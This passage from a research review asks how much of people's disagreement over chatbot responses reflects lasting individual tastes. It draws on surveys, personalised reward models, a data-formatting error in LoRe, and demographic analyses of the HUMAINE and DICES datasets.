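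| Value gap | Individual share of the variance | Two people agree | One person agrees with herself |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 69% | 69% |
| 1 | 13% | 67% | 71% |
| 2 | 36% | 62% | 76% |

The people are the same in every row. A researcher with only the first row's data would conclude, even after careful retesting, that these people had no individual tastes.

### A survey in five countries

To find out whether people differ in ways that ordinary responses hide, the researchers had the polling company YouGov recruit 15,000 people, with a nationally representative sample of 3,000 from each of five countries: the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each participant saw 20 of 60 everyday prompts, such as "Who were the Normans?" and "Help me talk to my mom", and chose the best of four responses. Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, wrote all four. One was its default response,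 and the researchers picked the other three to represent the two ends of a value dimension and a balanced position.

For 70% of the prompts, the dimension was one of two that the political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel derived from the World Values Survey. One runs from traditional values, such as religion and deference to authority, to secular-rational values. The other runs from survival values, which emphasise economic and physical security, to self-expression values. When the prompt asked how to make a budget, the survival response recommended an emergency fund, while the self-expression response suggested putting money into creative pursuits.

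Choosing the traditional or survival response scored 0, a balanced one 0.5, and a secular-rational or self-expression one 1. Each person's score on a dimension was the average across their choices. In every country the scores centred on the balanced position but spread widely around it. The two dimensions did not explain differences between countries, although they do in the World Values Survey, which asks about matters such as God, abortion and national pride. Zhang, Milli and colleagues suspect that everyday prompts are not political enough to reveal those differences.

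They also had 21 language models answer the same prompts, and used GPT-4o to judge where each answer fell relative to the balanced response. In English, nearly all the models' scores were on the secular-rational and self-expression side. The researchers report that the models' answers matched only 41% of people's preference scores, meaning that 41% of people scored at least as high as the lowest-scoring model on each dimension. Newer models have since replaced some of those tested, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

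The spread in people's scores is less informative than it looks because each score rests on few choices. Americans chose the default response 61% of the time, and the main analysis leaves those choices out. An American participant saw about 14 prompts on the two dimensions, so only five or six choices counted, or about three per dimension. If people chose at random among the three hand-picked responses, three times for each dimension, 74% would have a score other than 0.5 on any one dimension, and 40% would score at least 0.5 on both. If the models' lowest scores were close to 0.5, random choices that reflected no values would therefore produce a figure near 41%.

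Zhang, Milli and colleagues don't appear to compare the spread with this baseline. The models' scores would also cluster more tightly than people's even if the models' answers varied just as much, because each model's score is an average over all the prompts. Averaging can't explain why the models cluster on one side, though, so the survey is better evidence that models lean one way than that people have lasting differences. Checking whether participants' scores on half of their prompts predict their scores on the other half would test for lasting differences.

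### Asking for diverse values

Developers usually obtain candidate responses by running a model several times independently on the same prompt, with some randomness in word choice. Averaged across models, only 15% of sets of four such responses included at least one that expressed traditional values, and 30% included at least one that expressed survival values. Adding randomness didn't reliably help, because responses can vary in wording without varying in values. Adding more responses would raise these percentages slowly. If every response had the same chance of expressing traditional values, that chance would be about 4%, and it would take 23 responses per set to raise the 15% to 60%.

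Zhang, Milli and colleagues told the model to write four responses at once and make them "represent diverse values", without naming any values. With only those four responses, they reached 60%, and 53% for survival values. They call this negatively correlated sampling, because including one kind of response in a set makes another of the same kind less likely. For the prompt "I'm procrastinating, can we chat?", GPT-4o's four independent responses all began "Of course!" and asked what was on the user's mind. When it wrote four together, one proposed spending five minutes on the task, and another said that life isn't all about productivity.

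The researchers then tested whether the candidates affect what a model can learn. They had GPT-4o always choose the response that best expressed one value, such as traditional values. They trained Llama models on these choices, and GPT-4o judged whether the models expressed the value more after training than before. With one common training method, a small Llama model trained towards traditional values won 49% of these comparisons when the candidates were independent responses from a single model. It won 56% with PRISM's original responses, which came from 21 models, and 81% with negatively correlated sampling.

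Negatively correlated sampling gave the best result in 31 of the 32 combinations of value, training method and model. This is the strongest evidence for the paper's argument because the annotator's preference was known in advance. GPT-4o sometimes misjudged which response was more traditional, but it made the choices and graded the results by the same standard, so its mistakes are unlikely to explain why this sampling method did better. When the candidate responses were too similar, even a consistent preference had almost no effect on the trained model.

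### A dataset with many judges for each prompt

The researchers used this method to build Community Alignment, a dataset of 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 annotators in the same five countries. In each comparison, an annotator chose among four responses. The first comparison in every conversation had three diverse responses and a default one, and later comparisons had four diverse responses. The researchers told annotators to rely solely on their own opinion. Some conversations began with the annotator's own prompt and others with a prompt from a fixed list.

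At least ten annotators judged each of 2,582 prompt-response sets. In PRISM, only one person judged each prompt. When ten people judge the same set, researchers can measure agreement directly:

agreement = Σ n_k(n_k − 1) / (n(n − 1))

Here n is the number of annotators and n_k is the number who chose response k. If ten annotators split 5, 3, 1 and 1, the agreement is (20 + 6)/90, or 29%. It would average 25% if all four responses were equally popular. The average agreement over thousands of sets would measure how much of people's choices is shared.

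Measuring the individual component also requires many judgements from each person, and the median annotator made 67 comparisons. A researcher could compare two halves of each annotator's choices, as suggested for MultiPref. This would reveal general tastes, such as a preference for religious replies, but not a taste that affects only one prompt.

As of October 2026, nobody seems to have published an analysis that divides the disagreement in Community Alignment into shared and individual components. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) may come closest. It estimates separate preferences for Community Alignment's annotators and finds that they disagree in direction as well as strength. But estimates based on a few dozen choices would differ somewhat even if everyone had the same preferences.

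Researchers have published similar divisions for smaller datasets. In *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026), annotators chose between two stories, one of them by a model that reasons before it writes. The statistical model gave each pair of stories and each annotator a separate tendency to favour the reasoning model:

log-odds of choosing the reasoning model's story = average + pair + annotator

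The annotator term varied more than the pair term in 12 of 18 analyses, so who read the stories often mattered more than which stories they read. However, a single match-up between models had only 140 votes on overall preference.

In *Two Emojis of Difference* (2026), three annotators rated the emojis that several language models produced for the same sentences. Differences in how high the annotators rated overall accounted for 29.1% of the variance, their individual reactions to particular sentences for 22.9%, and their shared reactions to particular sentences for 7.3%. Another 32.6% was residual, which mixes taste in particular emojis with inconsistency. With only three annotators, these shares could easily change with different people, and removing any one annotator could change which model ranked first.

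### Responses written to divide people

Diverse responses can also make people seem more divided than they would be in ordinary use. For the survey, the researchers chose each prompt's value dimension partly by which one produced the most distinct and equally plausible responses. They then chose the kinds of prompt for Community Alignment's fixed list partly by where the survey had shown the most variation. *CommunityBench* (2026), a dataset built from Reddit comments, has a similar bias. Its creators rejected comments too similar to ones already selected, and discarded sets that didn't cover several levels of popularity and emotional tone.

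The survey itself contains evidence of how much people agree when an ordinary answer is available. The shares who chose the default response imply a minimum level of agreement in each country:

| Country | Chose the default response | Two people agree, at least |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 61% | 42% |
| Italy | 53% | 35% |
| France | 51% | 34% |
| Brazil | 45% | 30% |
| India | 35% | 26% |

The minimum is the agreement that would result if the remaining choices were spread evenly over the other three responses and the default were equally popular for every prompt. Any unevenness would raise agreement. Under the same assumptions, agreement on Americans' non-default choices is only 33%.

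Zhang, Milli and colleagues had a good reason to exclude choices of the default response from the value scores. The default response usually leaned towards secular-rational or self-expression values, so including it gave participants two options on that side. But many people may have chosen it simply because it was more useful. When the prompt asked how to change a flat tyre, the default response explained how to loosen the nuts, raise the car and fit the spare. The survival response offered a step-by-step guide but gave no steps, and the self-expression response called the job "a meditative process". A preference for the default here is mostly a shared judgement of quality.

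The table also shows that Indians chose the default response much less often than Americans did, a difference that does not appear in the value scores. The two groups' tastes may differ, but translation may also have affected the responses, and less careful participants would choose the default about 25% of the time.

*MixDPO* (2026), a paper on training models with preferences of different strengths, attributes the variety of preferences in a dataset to both its annotators and the values its prompts bring out. But it treats Anthropic's dataset on helpfulness and harmlessness as relatively uniform because the data have no demographic labels. The lack of labels isn't evidence that the annotators agreed, and Dsouza and Kovatchev's students often disagreed about similar conversations.

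The percentage of disagreement that is individual therefore depends on the prompts and responses used, as well as on the population. The right set of prompts and responses depends on what a developer wants to know. Independent responses from a chatbot show how often its users would disagree about the answers it already gives. Deliberately diverse responses can reveal that some users want an answer the chatbot rarely gives, but they don't show how often ordinary requests would divide users.

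## Reward models with a separate term for each user

Researchers can look for lasting tastes in preference data, as entrants in the Netflix contest did in film ratings, without asking anyone the same question twice. They train a reward model with a separate term for each user and check whether the term helps predict that user's choices on new prompts.

### Shared features and personal weights

Giving every user a reward model of her own would take too much data. Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization*, put the usual requirement at thousands of judgements per user. Many personal reward models therefore learn a small set of features from everyone's choices and let users differ only in how much weight they give each feature. Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*,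 write the design in a way that separates the shared part from the personal part:

r_u(x, y) = e(x, y) · V(w + d_u)

The left side is the model's score for how much user u will like response y to prompt x. e(x, y) is a 4,096-number embedding of the prompt and response, and V converts it into a few features, typically eight in this study. The weights in w are the same for everyone, and d_u is how much user u's weights differ from them. As in other reward models, the difference between two responses' scores determines how likely the user is to choose each one.

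Suppose a reward model has two features, brevity and the use of lists. Response A scores 2 points higher than response B on brevity and 1 point lower on lists. If the shared weights are 0.2 for brevity and 1 for lists, A's reward minus B's is 0.4 − 1 = −0.6, and a user whose weights match the shared ones picks A 35% of the time. Another user's weights differ from the shared ones by +0.5 for brevity and −0.3 for lists, so both of her weights are 0.7. For her, A's reward minus B's is 1.4 − 0.7 = 0.7, and she picks A 67% of the time.

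The model learns only a few numbers for each user, so a few of the user's choices might be enough to estimate them. But it can only represent tastes that amount to a set of weights on the shared features, the same for every prompt. It would not capture the database engineer's habit of reading the PostgreSQL prompt as a request for a terminal, unless that habit went along with a broader taste, such as a liking for literal role-play.

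The features don't have to match anything a person could name. Researchers can mix them in infinitely many ways without changing any scores, as long as they adjust the weights to compensate. Eldagla and colleagues therefore interpret the products Vw, which they call the population direction, and V(w + d_u), which they call the user's direction. Each is a list of 4,096 weights that apply directly to the embedding.

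### Gains for simulated users and for real people

Barreto and colleagues call the shared quantities reward features. They trained a small language model to learn these features from simulated raters. Each rater liked or disliked each of 13 properties of a response, such as its length or its number of adverbs, which allows 2¹³ = 8,192 different raters. Given ten choices from a new rater, a model with 32 features predicted around 70% of her other choices. Its advantage over a pooled model grew with the number of raters in the training data and with how much their tastes varied.

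In another experiment, Barreto and colleagues used eight or ten existing reward models as the users. Each model had learned from real people's choices but averaged over many people. The researchers kept only the examples on which at least three models disagreed with the majority. In most cases, personal weights did at least as well as a pooled model. Neither experiment measured the gain for an individual person.

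Shenfeld and colleagues report that their method, PReF, beat a pooled model by 10–15% in AUC with fewer than ten answers from a new user. AUC (also called AUROC) is here the chance that the model gives a higher probability to a response the user chose than to one she rejected in another pair. But language models simulated the users' choices. One dataset had 84 simulated users, each with two traits, such as a preference for concise answers. The other took its prompts and responses from PRISM. Because PRISM's participants hadn't judged the same responses, the researchers replaced their choices with about 50 simulated ones per prompt.

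Twenty-eight volunteers also tested PReF, each choosing between responses to 30 prompts. The first 15 choices set the volunteer's weights. In the other 15, the volunteer chose between GPT-4o's ordinary response and a personalised version of it. Volunteers preferred the personalised version 67% of the time (95% confidence interval 57% to 77%).

This is encouraging, but it doesn't show that the personal part was responsible. Most people might have liked the revised responses regardless of whose weights guided the revision. The researchers could have checked this by showing volunteers some responses tailored to someone else, or by comparing models tuned to one person with models tuned to everyone.

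Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's in My Human Feedback?*, made a comparison with a shared model on real people's choices. They used a sparse autoencoder, a network that redescribes an embedding with a few active features, to find 32 ways in which the responses in Community Alignment differ. A language model then described each feature in words. To find out which features divide people, the researchers fitted this model to each feature in turn:

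log-odds of choosing A = constant + b_a × feature difference + c × length difference

Each annotator a has their own weight b_a for a feature, and the standard deviation of these weights measures how much annotators differ. The standard deviation was largest, at 0.42, for writing in paragraphs rather than bulleted lists, and did not exceed 0.22 for any other feature. Annotators as a group strongly preferred lists, but by the model's estimate 18% preferred paragraphs.

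If the weights follow a normal distribution, as the model assumes, the 18% implies a mean of about −0.38. Most annotators therefore preferred lists, but to different degrees. Some of the spread may reflect carelessness, because an annotator who chooses at random has a weight near zero. The 18% also depends on assuming a normal distribution. If a group of careless annotators widened the distribution, its tail would include people who don't prefer paragraphs.

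The prediction test is stronger evidence. Movva and colleagues learned shared weights from the half of annotators with the fewest judgements. For each of the other annotators, they learned a personal weight on paragraphs versus lists from up to 16 conversations, then predicted that person's choices in their other conversations. The personal weight raised AUC by up to 1.1%, a statistically significant gain. So at least one personal preference seems to persist across conversations, though it concerns formatting rather than what the user was asking for.

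*When Personalization Meets Reality* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2025) found a similar contrast between simulated and real users within a single study. It compared eight methods on three datasets, two of them with simulated users. In the third, five real annotators chose between summaries of Reddit posts, and personal and pooled models performed about equally well, except for one method that did badly on all three datasets.

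| Work | Result with simulated users | Result with real people |
|---|---|---|
| Barreto and colleagues | Larger gains when tastes vary more | Not measured |
| Shenfeld and colleagues | AUC 10–15% above a pooled model | 67% wins over GPT-4o, with no pooled model compared |
| Movva and colleagues | Not tested | AUC up to 1.1% above shared weights |
| Dong and colleagues | Methods up to 36% apart | Personal and pooled models about equal |

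Dong and colleagues attribute the contrast to differences in the room for personalisation, which they define as the gap between a pooled model's accuracy and a person's self-consistency. Their simulated users are perfectly consistent and often disagree with one another, so the gap is large. The five real annotators each sided with the majority in 81% to 87% of cases, so a pooled model could already satisfy them most of the time, though nobody had measured how consistent each annotator was.

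Self-agreement slightly understates the highest accuracy a personal model can reach. If people repeat 68% of their choices, as in the small retest described earlier, that maximum is about 76% under the normal model, far below the 100% possible with simulated users.

### A formatting error in LoRe's data

Another favourable result has since come into doubt. *LoRe* (2025), which uses the same basic design, reported more accurate predictions than earlier methods for both existing and new users. When Eldagla and colleagues ran its published code, they found that it stored the chosen response as plain text and the rejected response as a list, so the rejected text reached the model with extra brackets, quotation marks and commas. The model could identify the chosen response from the punctuation without learning anything about what people liked.

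With this error, the code correctly predicted about 98% of choices it hadn't trained on. When Eldagla and colleagues formatted both responses the same way, accuracy fell to about 59%, no better than the reward model that LoRe starts from. LoRe's developers told them privately that the error had affected the published figures. An accuracy of 98% was also implausible because people often change their minds when they choose again between the same responses.

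Eldagla and colleagues corrected a second mistake. LoRe is designed to keep its features close to the original reward model's scoring direction, but the code took that direction from the wrong part of the network. The published accuracies are therefore no longer good evidence for the design, though neither mistake shows that it is bad.

### Removing the personal weights

Eldagla and colleagues then tested their own version, Reward Basis Decomposition, alongside the corrected LoRe. LoRe requires each user's weights to be positive and add up to one, so with a single feature, all users must have the same taste. Reward Basis Decomposition allows negative weights, so one user can like a feature that another dislikes.

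The main test used 200 people from Community Alignment who had judged responses in English, with a median of 225 preference pairs each. If each choice among four responses yields three pairs, the median is about 75 choices. The researchers set aside whole conversation turns for testing, so pairs from the same choice couldn't appear in both training and testing.

The original reward model, Skywork, predicted 64% of the held-out choices. Reward Basis Decomposition predicted 67%, while LoRe predicted only 61%, although it had matched 99.5% of the choices in its training data. A model with personal weights can therefore fit people's past choices almost perfectly and still predict new ones poorly.

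To find the source of the 3-point gain over Skywork, the researchers set every d_u to zero. Accuracy changed by −0.0007 ± 0.0019, less than a tenth of a percentage point, so the gain had come entirely from the shared weights.

A penalty on large departures could have caused this result by holding the personal weights too close to zero, but removing it didn't help, and neither did any of the eight other settings tried. There was also no gain among the 37 people with at least 250 pairs each. The single-feature version allows a user's taste to be the opposite of everyone else's, but this happened in only 13 of 1,000 fits.

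New users provided another test. The researchers learned the features and shared weights from 140 people, froze them, and then learned only the departures of 60 others:

| Pairs from each new user | Shared weights only | With personal weights |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 66.6% | 65.4% |
| 10 | 66.6% | 65.5% |
| 25 | 66.6% | 66.3% |
| 50 | 66.6% | 66.1% |

Personal weights never improved performance. With five and ten pairs, they lowered it by about as much as it varied between runs, probably because they fit noise in a few choices. The shared weights scored 3 points higher than Skywork on people whose choices were not used in training.

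In a larger sample, the researchers divided 941 people into two groups and learned a population direction from each. One group's direction predicted the other group's choices almost as well as that group's own direction did (67.0% compared with 67.2%).

A direction learned from PRISM was less useful for another set of responses. It predicted 60% of choices in Community Alignment, while Skywork predicted 64%. So the part of their judgements that people share is partly specific to a dataset, which fits with the fact that a dataset's candidate responses limit which tastes it can reveal.

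### The tastes that the model could find

To test whether their method would find personal tastes if they existed, Eldagla and colleagues created 60 artificial users with known tastes and had them all judge the same pool of responses. A single shared direction predicted 52% of their choices, and each user's own direction predicted 91%. On average over several runs, a user's own direction was 40 percentage points more accurate than another user's. In PRISM and Community Alignment, this advantage was about zero.

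The artificial users' preferences were much easier to learn than people's are. Their choices were always consistent, and the researchers discarded pairs about which a user was nearly indifferent. Each user's taste was also a direction in the same embedding that the model takes as input, so it had exactly the form the model assumes. The test shows that the method works under these conditions, but people's tastes may be weaker or take another form.

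PRISM's 1,029 participants had a median of only 15 pairs each, so Eldagla and colleagues checked separately whether that was enough data. They took the real differences between responses' embeddings and added an artificial preference along one direction, positive for one group of users and negative for another. With 15 pairs per user, accuracy rose from 54% to 83%, so 15 pairs can be enough to find a personal taste.

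But the artificial preference was very strong. Even the weakest version added a signal half as large as the typical difference between two embeddings. In 4,096 dimensions, a difference normally extends only about 1/√4,096, or 1.6%, of its length along a randomly chosen direction. The artificial signal was therefore about 30 times as strong as the usual variation among PRISM's responses in such a direction. Eldagla and colleagues acknowledge that their controls don't rule out weaker preferences, and the null result on PRISM is little evidence against them.

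The null result from Community Alignment is stronger. Under the normal model used earlier, an accuracy of 67% means the predictions explain about 26% of the variation in people's preferences. At that level, explaining another 1% of the variation would raise accuracy by about 0.4 points, which is near the largest gain compatible with the variation between runs. The personal weights therefore captured roughly 1% of the variation in preferences at most.

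By comparison, private taste accounted for 33% to 41% of the variation in Hönekopp's ratings of faces. The two figures measure different things, because his method counted every lasting reaction to a particular face, including reactions that no general taste could have predicted. Still, the responses in Community Alignment were designed to express diverse values, so the dataset should have been well suited to detecting strong general tastes for particular values, if people had them.

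Verbosity was the most common cause of disagreement in MultiPref and HelpSteer2. In Community Alignment, however, always picking the response with more words predicted only 51% of choices. Length may hardly have mattered there, or some people may have liked long answers and others short ones, but in that case personal weights should have improved the predictions. The responses may also have been too similar in length for the preference to show.

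### Whether the embedding hides what divides people

The embeddings came from Skywork, which was trained on pooled choices. A property that half of people like and half dislike doesn't help predict pooled choices, so the embeddings may represent it poorly, in which case no personal weights could recover it. Barreto and colleagues' experiments support this concern. When they put personal weights on features learned without rater identities, the result was no better than a pooled model. Their main model did better because it used rater identities while learning the features.

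Reward Basis Decomposition falls between these two cases. It learns V from data that records who made each choice, but it can't change the underlying embedding. That embedding contains a good deal of information that Skywork's own scores leave out. The population direction predicted choices better than Skywork did, even though it was almost unrelated to Skywork's direction, with a cosine of 0.05 (1 would mean the same direction and 0 no relation).

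The embedding also represented formatting clearly. Estimates of the formatting direction from two separate halves of the example texts were nearly the same. The embedding was much worse at distinguishing values. The directions for "safety" and "values" had a cosine of 0.98, so users who cared about one would look almost the same as users who cared about the other. The null result is therefore better evidence against strong personal tastes in formatting than against lasting differences in values. An embedding trained with knowledge of who made each choice would be a better test.

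A reward model can also have information about a user and fail to use it. *Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) contains 2,830 questions, each from a different user and each with a rubric listing what that user wanted the answer to cover. For each question, a language model wrote one response that followed the rubric and one that avoided it. Adding the user's past questions to a reward model's input made it less accurate at choosing between the two. When another model first turned those past questions into a predicted rubric, accuracy recovered and was often higher than without any history.

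The same benchmark shows how easily a shared preference can look personal. In one subject area, the best reward model picked the response that followed the rubric 75.9% of the time without knowing anything about the user, so some of what the rubrics asked for must have appealed to people in general. Human annotators also rated the responses that followed the rubric 4.9 to 5.0 out of 5 for helpfulness, and the rejected ones 4.3 to 4.6. The predicted rubrics may have helped partly by spelling out what anyone asking the question would want. Because each user asked only one question, the benchmark can't show whether a taste persists from one request to the next.

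### A small gain and a null result on the same dataset

Movva and colleagues' gain in AUC and Eldagla and colleagues' null result on accuracy both come from Community Alignment, but they may not conflict. Accuracy changes only when a personal weight reverses the predicted winner, while AUC also improves when the model becomes more confident about the pairs it gets right. Most annotators preferred lists, but to different degrees, so personal weights would often change the model's confidence without changing its prediction.

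The expected gain in accuracy is small even for the minority who preferred paragraphs. Suppose format differs noticeably in one in eight pairs, and 18% of annotators choose paragraphs in 60% of those pairs. For these annotators, a shared model that always predicts lists is right in 40% of those pairs, while a personal model that predicts paragraphs is right in 60%. Across all pairs and annotators, the gain is 1/8 × 18% × 20 points, or about 0.45 points. Eldagla and colleagues could easily have missed an effect of that size.

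The two models were also built differently. Movva and colleagues added one personal weight to a simple model with a few dozen features, which left more for that weight to explain. Their features came from a general-purpose text embedding rather than from a reward model trained on pooled choices. They also tested one taste at a time, which makes a small, specific taste easier to detect, whereas Eldagla and colleagues' model had to discover which features mattered and learn several weights for each person.

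Together, the results suggest that people in Community Alignment have some lasting general tastes, but that these do little to predict their choices. Neither study tested whether people differ consistently in how they interpret particular requests.

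## HUMAINE and DICES: how much demographic groups explain

A developer who can't learn each user's tastes might rely on facts that are easier to find out, such as the user's age or country. This would work well if people's lasting differences were mostly differences between demographic groups. Two projects have enough demographic data to test this. HUMAINE asks people in the UK and US which of two chatbots they prefer, and DICES asks people whether a chatbot's replies are safe.

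### Predicting which chatbot a person will choose

Prolific's *The State of HUMAINE* covers 23,707 people, 51 models and 50,769 decisive votes up to June 2026. Participants talk to two anonymous chatbots about a topic they choose. They then compare the chatbots on task performance, communication style, fluidity and trust, and pick an overall winner or call a tie.

Prolific tried to predict the winners from features of the conversations, such as length, hedging and quality scores from a language model. Accuracy stalled at about 66%, including for people whose votes the predictor hadn't seen. Having a language model compare the two conversations directly, and showing it the participant's past reasoning, changed accuracy by only about a point. Models that allowed for several hidden types of participant with different preferences didn't help either.

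Prolific concludes that people who pick a winner mostly agree about which response is better. HUMAINE can't test this directly, because participants chose their own subjects, so only one person judged each conversation. Under the normal model used earlier, an accuracy of 66% means the features explain about 23% of the variation in preferences, so the shared component is probably at least that large. The rest could be individual taste, inconsistency, or shared judgements of qualities the features miss.

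Prolific also found that a single factor explains 65% of the variance in participants' five ratings, and suggests that this is why accuracy stops near 66%. But the two percentages aren't comparable, because a predictor that explained 65% of the variation in preferences would be right about 80% of the time.

Personal histories failed to predict winners, but this is only weak evidence against lasting tastes, because most histories were very short. Only 9,681 participants made two or more comparisons, and 2,386 made five or more. The match-ups may also have been unusually hard to predict. *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (Petrova, Gordon and Blindow, 2026), a paper on an earlier stage of HUMAINE, describes an algorithm that favoured match-ups with the most uncertain outcomes. People's tastes will seem less shared when the options are close in quality, as with Hönekopp's middling faces.

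Prolific says it hasn't yet run a test-retest study, so the missing third could be taste or inconsistency. If participants were only as consistent as those in the small retest described earlier, even a perfect predictor would reach only about 76%, and most of the missing third would be inconsistency. Prolific, which sells participant recruitment, produced the report itself. It also doesn't release the conversations, which makes the prediction tests hard for outsiders to repeat.

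### Styles of judging

Prolific did find lasting differences in how people fill in the comparison. It sorts decisive votes into three families:

| Family | What the participant does | Share of votes |
|---|---|---|
| Sweep | Favours the winner on everything, with at most one tie | 42% |
| Focus | Favours the winner on some dimensions and calls the rest ties | 41% |
| Flip | Prefers the loser on at least one dimension | 17% |

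Someone casts a flip vote if they pick the friendlier chatbot even though the other did the task better. Prolific distinguishes about 15 finer patterns within these families. People repeated a pattern 2.7 times as often as expected by chance, even across different subjects and sessions.

A participant's history also helped predict whether she would choose a winner or call a tie, raising AUC from 0.56 to between 0.65 and 0.70. This is an individual difference, but like general harshness, it doesn't help a system decide which of two responses to give her.

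These styles can't explain people's choices because Prolific computes them from the same ratings. For the most frequently compared pairs of models, a model's share of wins varied by 25 to 40 percentage points between styles. That could happen even if everyone had the same tastes, because a charming but inaccurate chatbot will win many of the votes decided by communication and few of those decided by accuracy. Some of the repetition could also come from habits that have little to do with the chatbots, such as ticking the same side throughout the form. Prolific plans to measure participants' psychology separately and test whether it predicts their style.

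### A weak guide to individuals that still moves rankings

According to Prolific, age, country, education and ethnicity together explain about 1% of how people judge, but the evidence is mostly not about which chatbot people prefer. The 1% is the share of variation in how much participants wrote in optional comments. For styles, Prolific reports a Cramér's V of about 0.05. This statistic measures the association between two sets of categories, from 0 for none to 1 for a perfect match. With two categories in each set, its square is the share of variance explained, so 0.05 would mean 0.25%.

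The more relevant finding is that participants' profiles didn't help predict winners, although Prolific gives no separate figure for demographics. Other research also suggests that demographics leave a lot unexplained. *Prolific Data May Misestimate Some AI Attitudes* (Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis, 2026) found that attitudes to AI differed substantially between a Prolific sample and a nationally representative American one, even though the Prolific sample closely matched the census for age and sex.

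Yet Prolific also reports that Qwen's flagship and the DeepSeek models rank three to four places higher in the US than in the UK, while Claude Opus and GPT-chat models rank three to four places higher in the UK. Both findings can be true. Suppose seven chatbots win 53%, 52%, 51%, 50%, 49%, 48% and 47% of their votes, and these rates are the same in both countries except for the fourth chatbot, which wins 52.5% in the US and 47.5% in the UK. It ranks second in the US and sixth in the UK. But knowing a voter's country lets you correctly predict votes on that chatbot only 52.5% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, and country explains 0.25% of the variance in those votes.

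Averaging over many people reveals small differences between groups because people's other differences cancel out, but some chance variation remains. HUMAINE has about 2,000 decisive votes per model. If half come from each country, chance alone would produce a gap of more than 4 points for about one model in 15. Some of the shifts in rank may therefore be noise, particularly in the middle of the table, where many models are nearly tied.

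The earlier paper found larger shifts by age. A model's rank in one age group differed from its overall rank by an average of 2.8 places out of 28, compared with 1.5 for politics and 1.3 for ethnicity. Mistral's Magistral Medium came second among British 18–34-year-olds and tenth among those aged 55 and over. To estimate these differences, Petrova and colleagues gave each model a general skill θ and adjustments u for each group:

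lead of A over B = (θ_A − θ_B) + (u_A − u_B)/√3

Here u is the sum of the adjustments for the participant's age, ethnicity and political affiliation. The model has no term for the individual participant, so it can estimate how much groups differ but not how much people within a group differ.

### Safety ratings in DICES

Demographics could matter more for judgements of harm, since some groups are more exposed to particular harms. *DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) collected conversations in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot into unsafe replies. In one part of the dataset, 123 Americans each judged the same 350 conversations. The researchers aimed for equal numbers from 12 combinations of age group and ethnicity, and later removed 19 of them for low-quality work. A second part has 990 conversations, each with 60 to 70 ratings by people in the US and India.

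Annotators answered 16 questions about possible harms in each of the 350 conversations, and a single "unsafe" answer made the whole conversation count as unsafe. This rule turns small differences between annotators into large ones. Someone who flags 1% of the questions by mistake will call 15% of harmless conversations unsafe, and someone who flags 4% will call 48% of them unsafe. An annotator's general harshness matters here, unlike in a choice between two responses, because a developer may use safety ratings to decide what a chatbot refuses to say.

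Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues (2023), in *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety*, analysed about 100,000 of these ratings with multilevel models, which estimate a separate level for each annotator and each conversation. They then added demographics and the phase in which the researchers had collected the rating:

| What the model includes | Variance explained by everything | Variance explained by demographics and phase |
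|---|---|---|
| Annotators and conversations | 58.8% | 0% |
| Demographics and phase as well | 60.4% | 28.1% |
| Combinations with ethnicity as well | 60.4% | 29.7% |

The 28.1% includes phase, which had the largest effects, so it isn't the share due to demographics alone. The total rose by only 1.6 points because the first model already estimated each annotator's harshness. Demographics can account for part of that harshness, but they add little once an annotator's ratings are known. The models have no term for an annotator's reaction to a particular conversation, so the remaining 40% combines such reactions with inconsistency.

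Homan and colleagues fitted a second set of models to conversations whose severity experts had judged. They scored each model by the log probability it gave to ratings left out of the fitting. Adding combinations of ethnicity with gender, age, education and severity improved the score by 6, while letting the effect of severity vary by annotator improved it by 39. Both gains are small for tens of thousands of ratings, but the larger one came from differences between individuals.

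Other safety studies report that groups do predict ratings. *Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment* (2026) found that both demographics and cultural background did so in regressions on several datasets. It reports the percentage they explain of the variance in how high or low annotators generally rate, which can make their effect sound larger than it is. If these general differences between annotators account for 10% of all variance in ratings and culture explains a fifth of that, culture explains 2% of the total.

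### Knowing the group and knowing the person

Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Demographics*, compared the two kinds of information directly. They trained a language model to predict each annotator's ratings on five tasks, including safety in DICES. One version saw only the text. Others also saw the annotator's age, gender, race and education, or a number that identified her, or both:

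| Added to the text | Known annotators, new texts | New annotators |
|---|---|---|
| Demographics | Small gain | Almost no gain |
| Identifying number | Larger gain | Almost no gain |
| Both | About the same as the number alone | Almost no gain |

An annotator's number can't help the model predict new annotators' ratings, because their numbers weren't in the training data. Demographics should help with new annotators if people in the same group rate alike, but they hardly helped. For known annotators, the benefit of demographics came mainly from people whose combination of attributes was unique in the test data. The politeness data, for example, had only one Black man aged 40 to 44 with a graduate degree, so the description could identify him. Common combinations gave no consistent gain.

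These results are good evidence that annotators have lasting habits, since the identifying numbers improved predictions for new texts. They don't show whether those habits are general harshness or tastes that vary from text to text. The DICES result may exaggerate the benefit of the identifying numbers. The paper's breakdown of the data lists 123 annotators, which suggests that the experiment included the 19 whom Aroyo and colleagues had removed. Some of those 19 gave every conversation the same label, which is easy to predict with a model that uses their identifying numbers. But the same pattern of results appeared in the other four tasks.

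The null result for new annotators doesn't rule out weak group differences. For DICES, the model learned from only 86 people, with few examples of each combination of attributes. Orlikowski and colleagues also cite a 2023 study by Fleisig and colleagues in which demographics improved predictions and annotators' ID numbers made them worse.

Earlier work had already found small effects. In Hu and Collier's *Quantifying the Persona Effect in LLM Simulations* (2024), annotators' characteristics explained between 0.5% and 10.6% of the variance in ratings in each of ten datasets on subjects such as toxicity and irony. The highest figure came from a dataset that also recorded attitudes and behaviour. The range is similar to the 2.3% to 6.9% for ratings of harm in PluriHarms. Similar characteristics explained 72% of the variance in Americans' votes for president in 2012, so the method can detect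 strong group differences.

However, Hu and Collier's analysis, like the PluriHarms one, assumed that a characteristic has the same effect on every text. Their percentages therefore mostly measure how harshly groups rate texts in general. They leave out group differences over particular texts, which are most relevant to how a chatbot should answer a given request.

### The case for taking groups seriously

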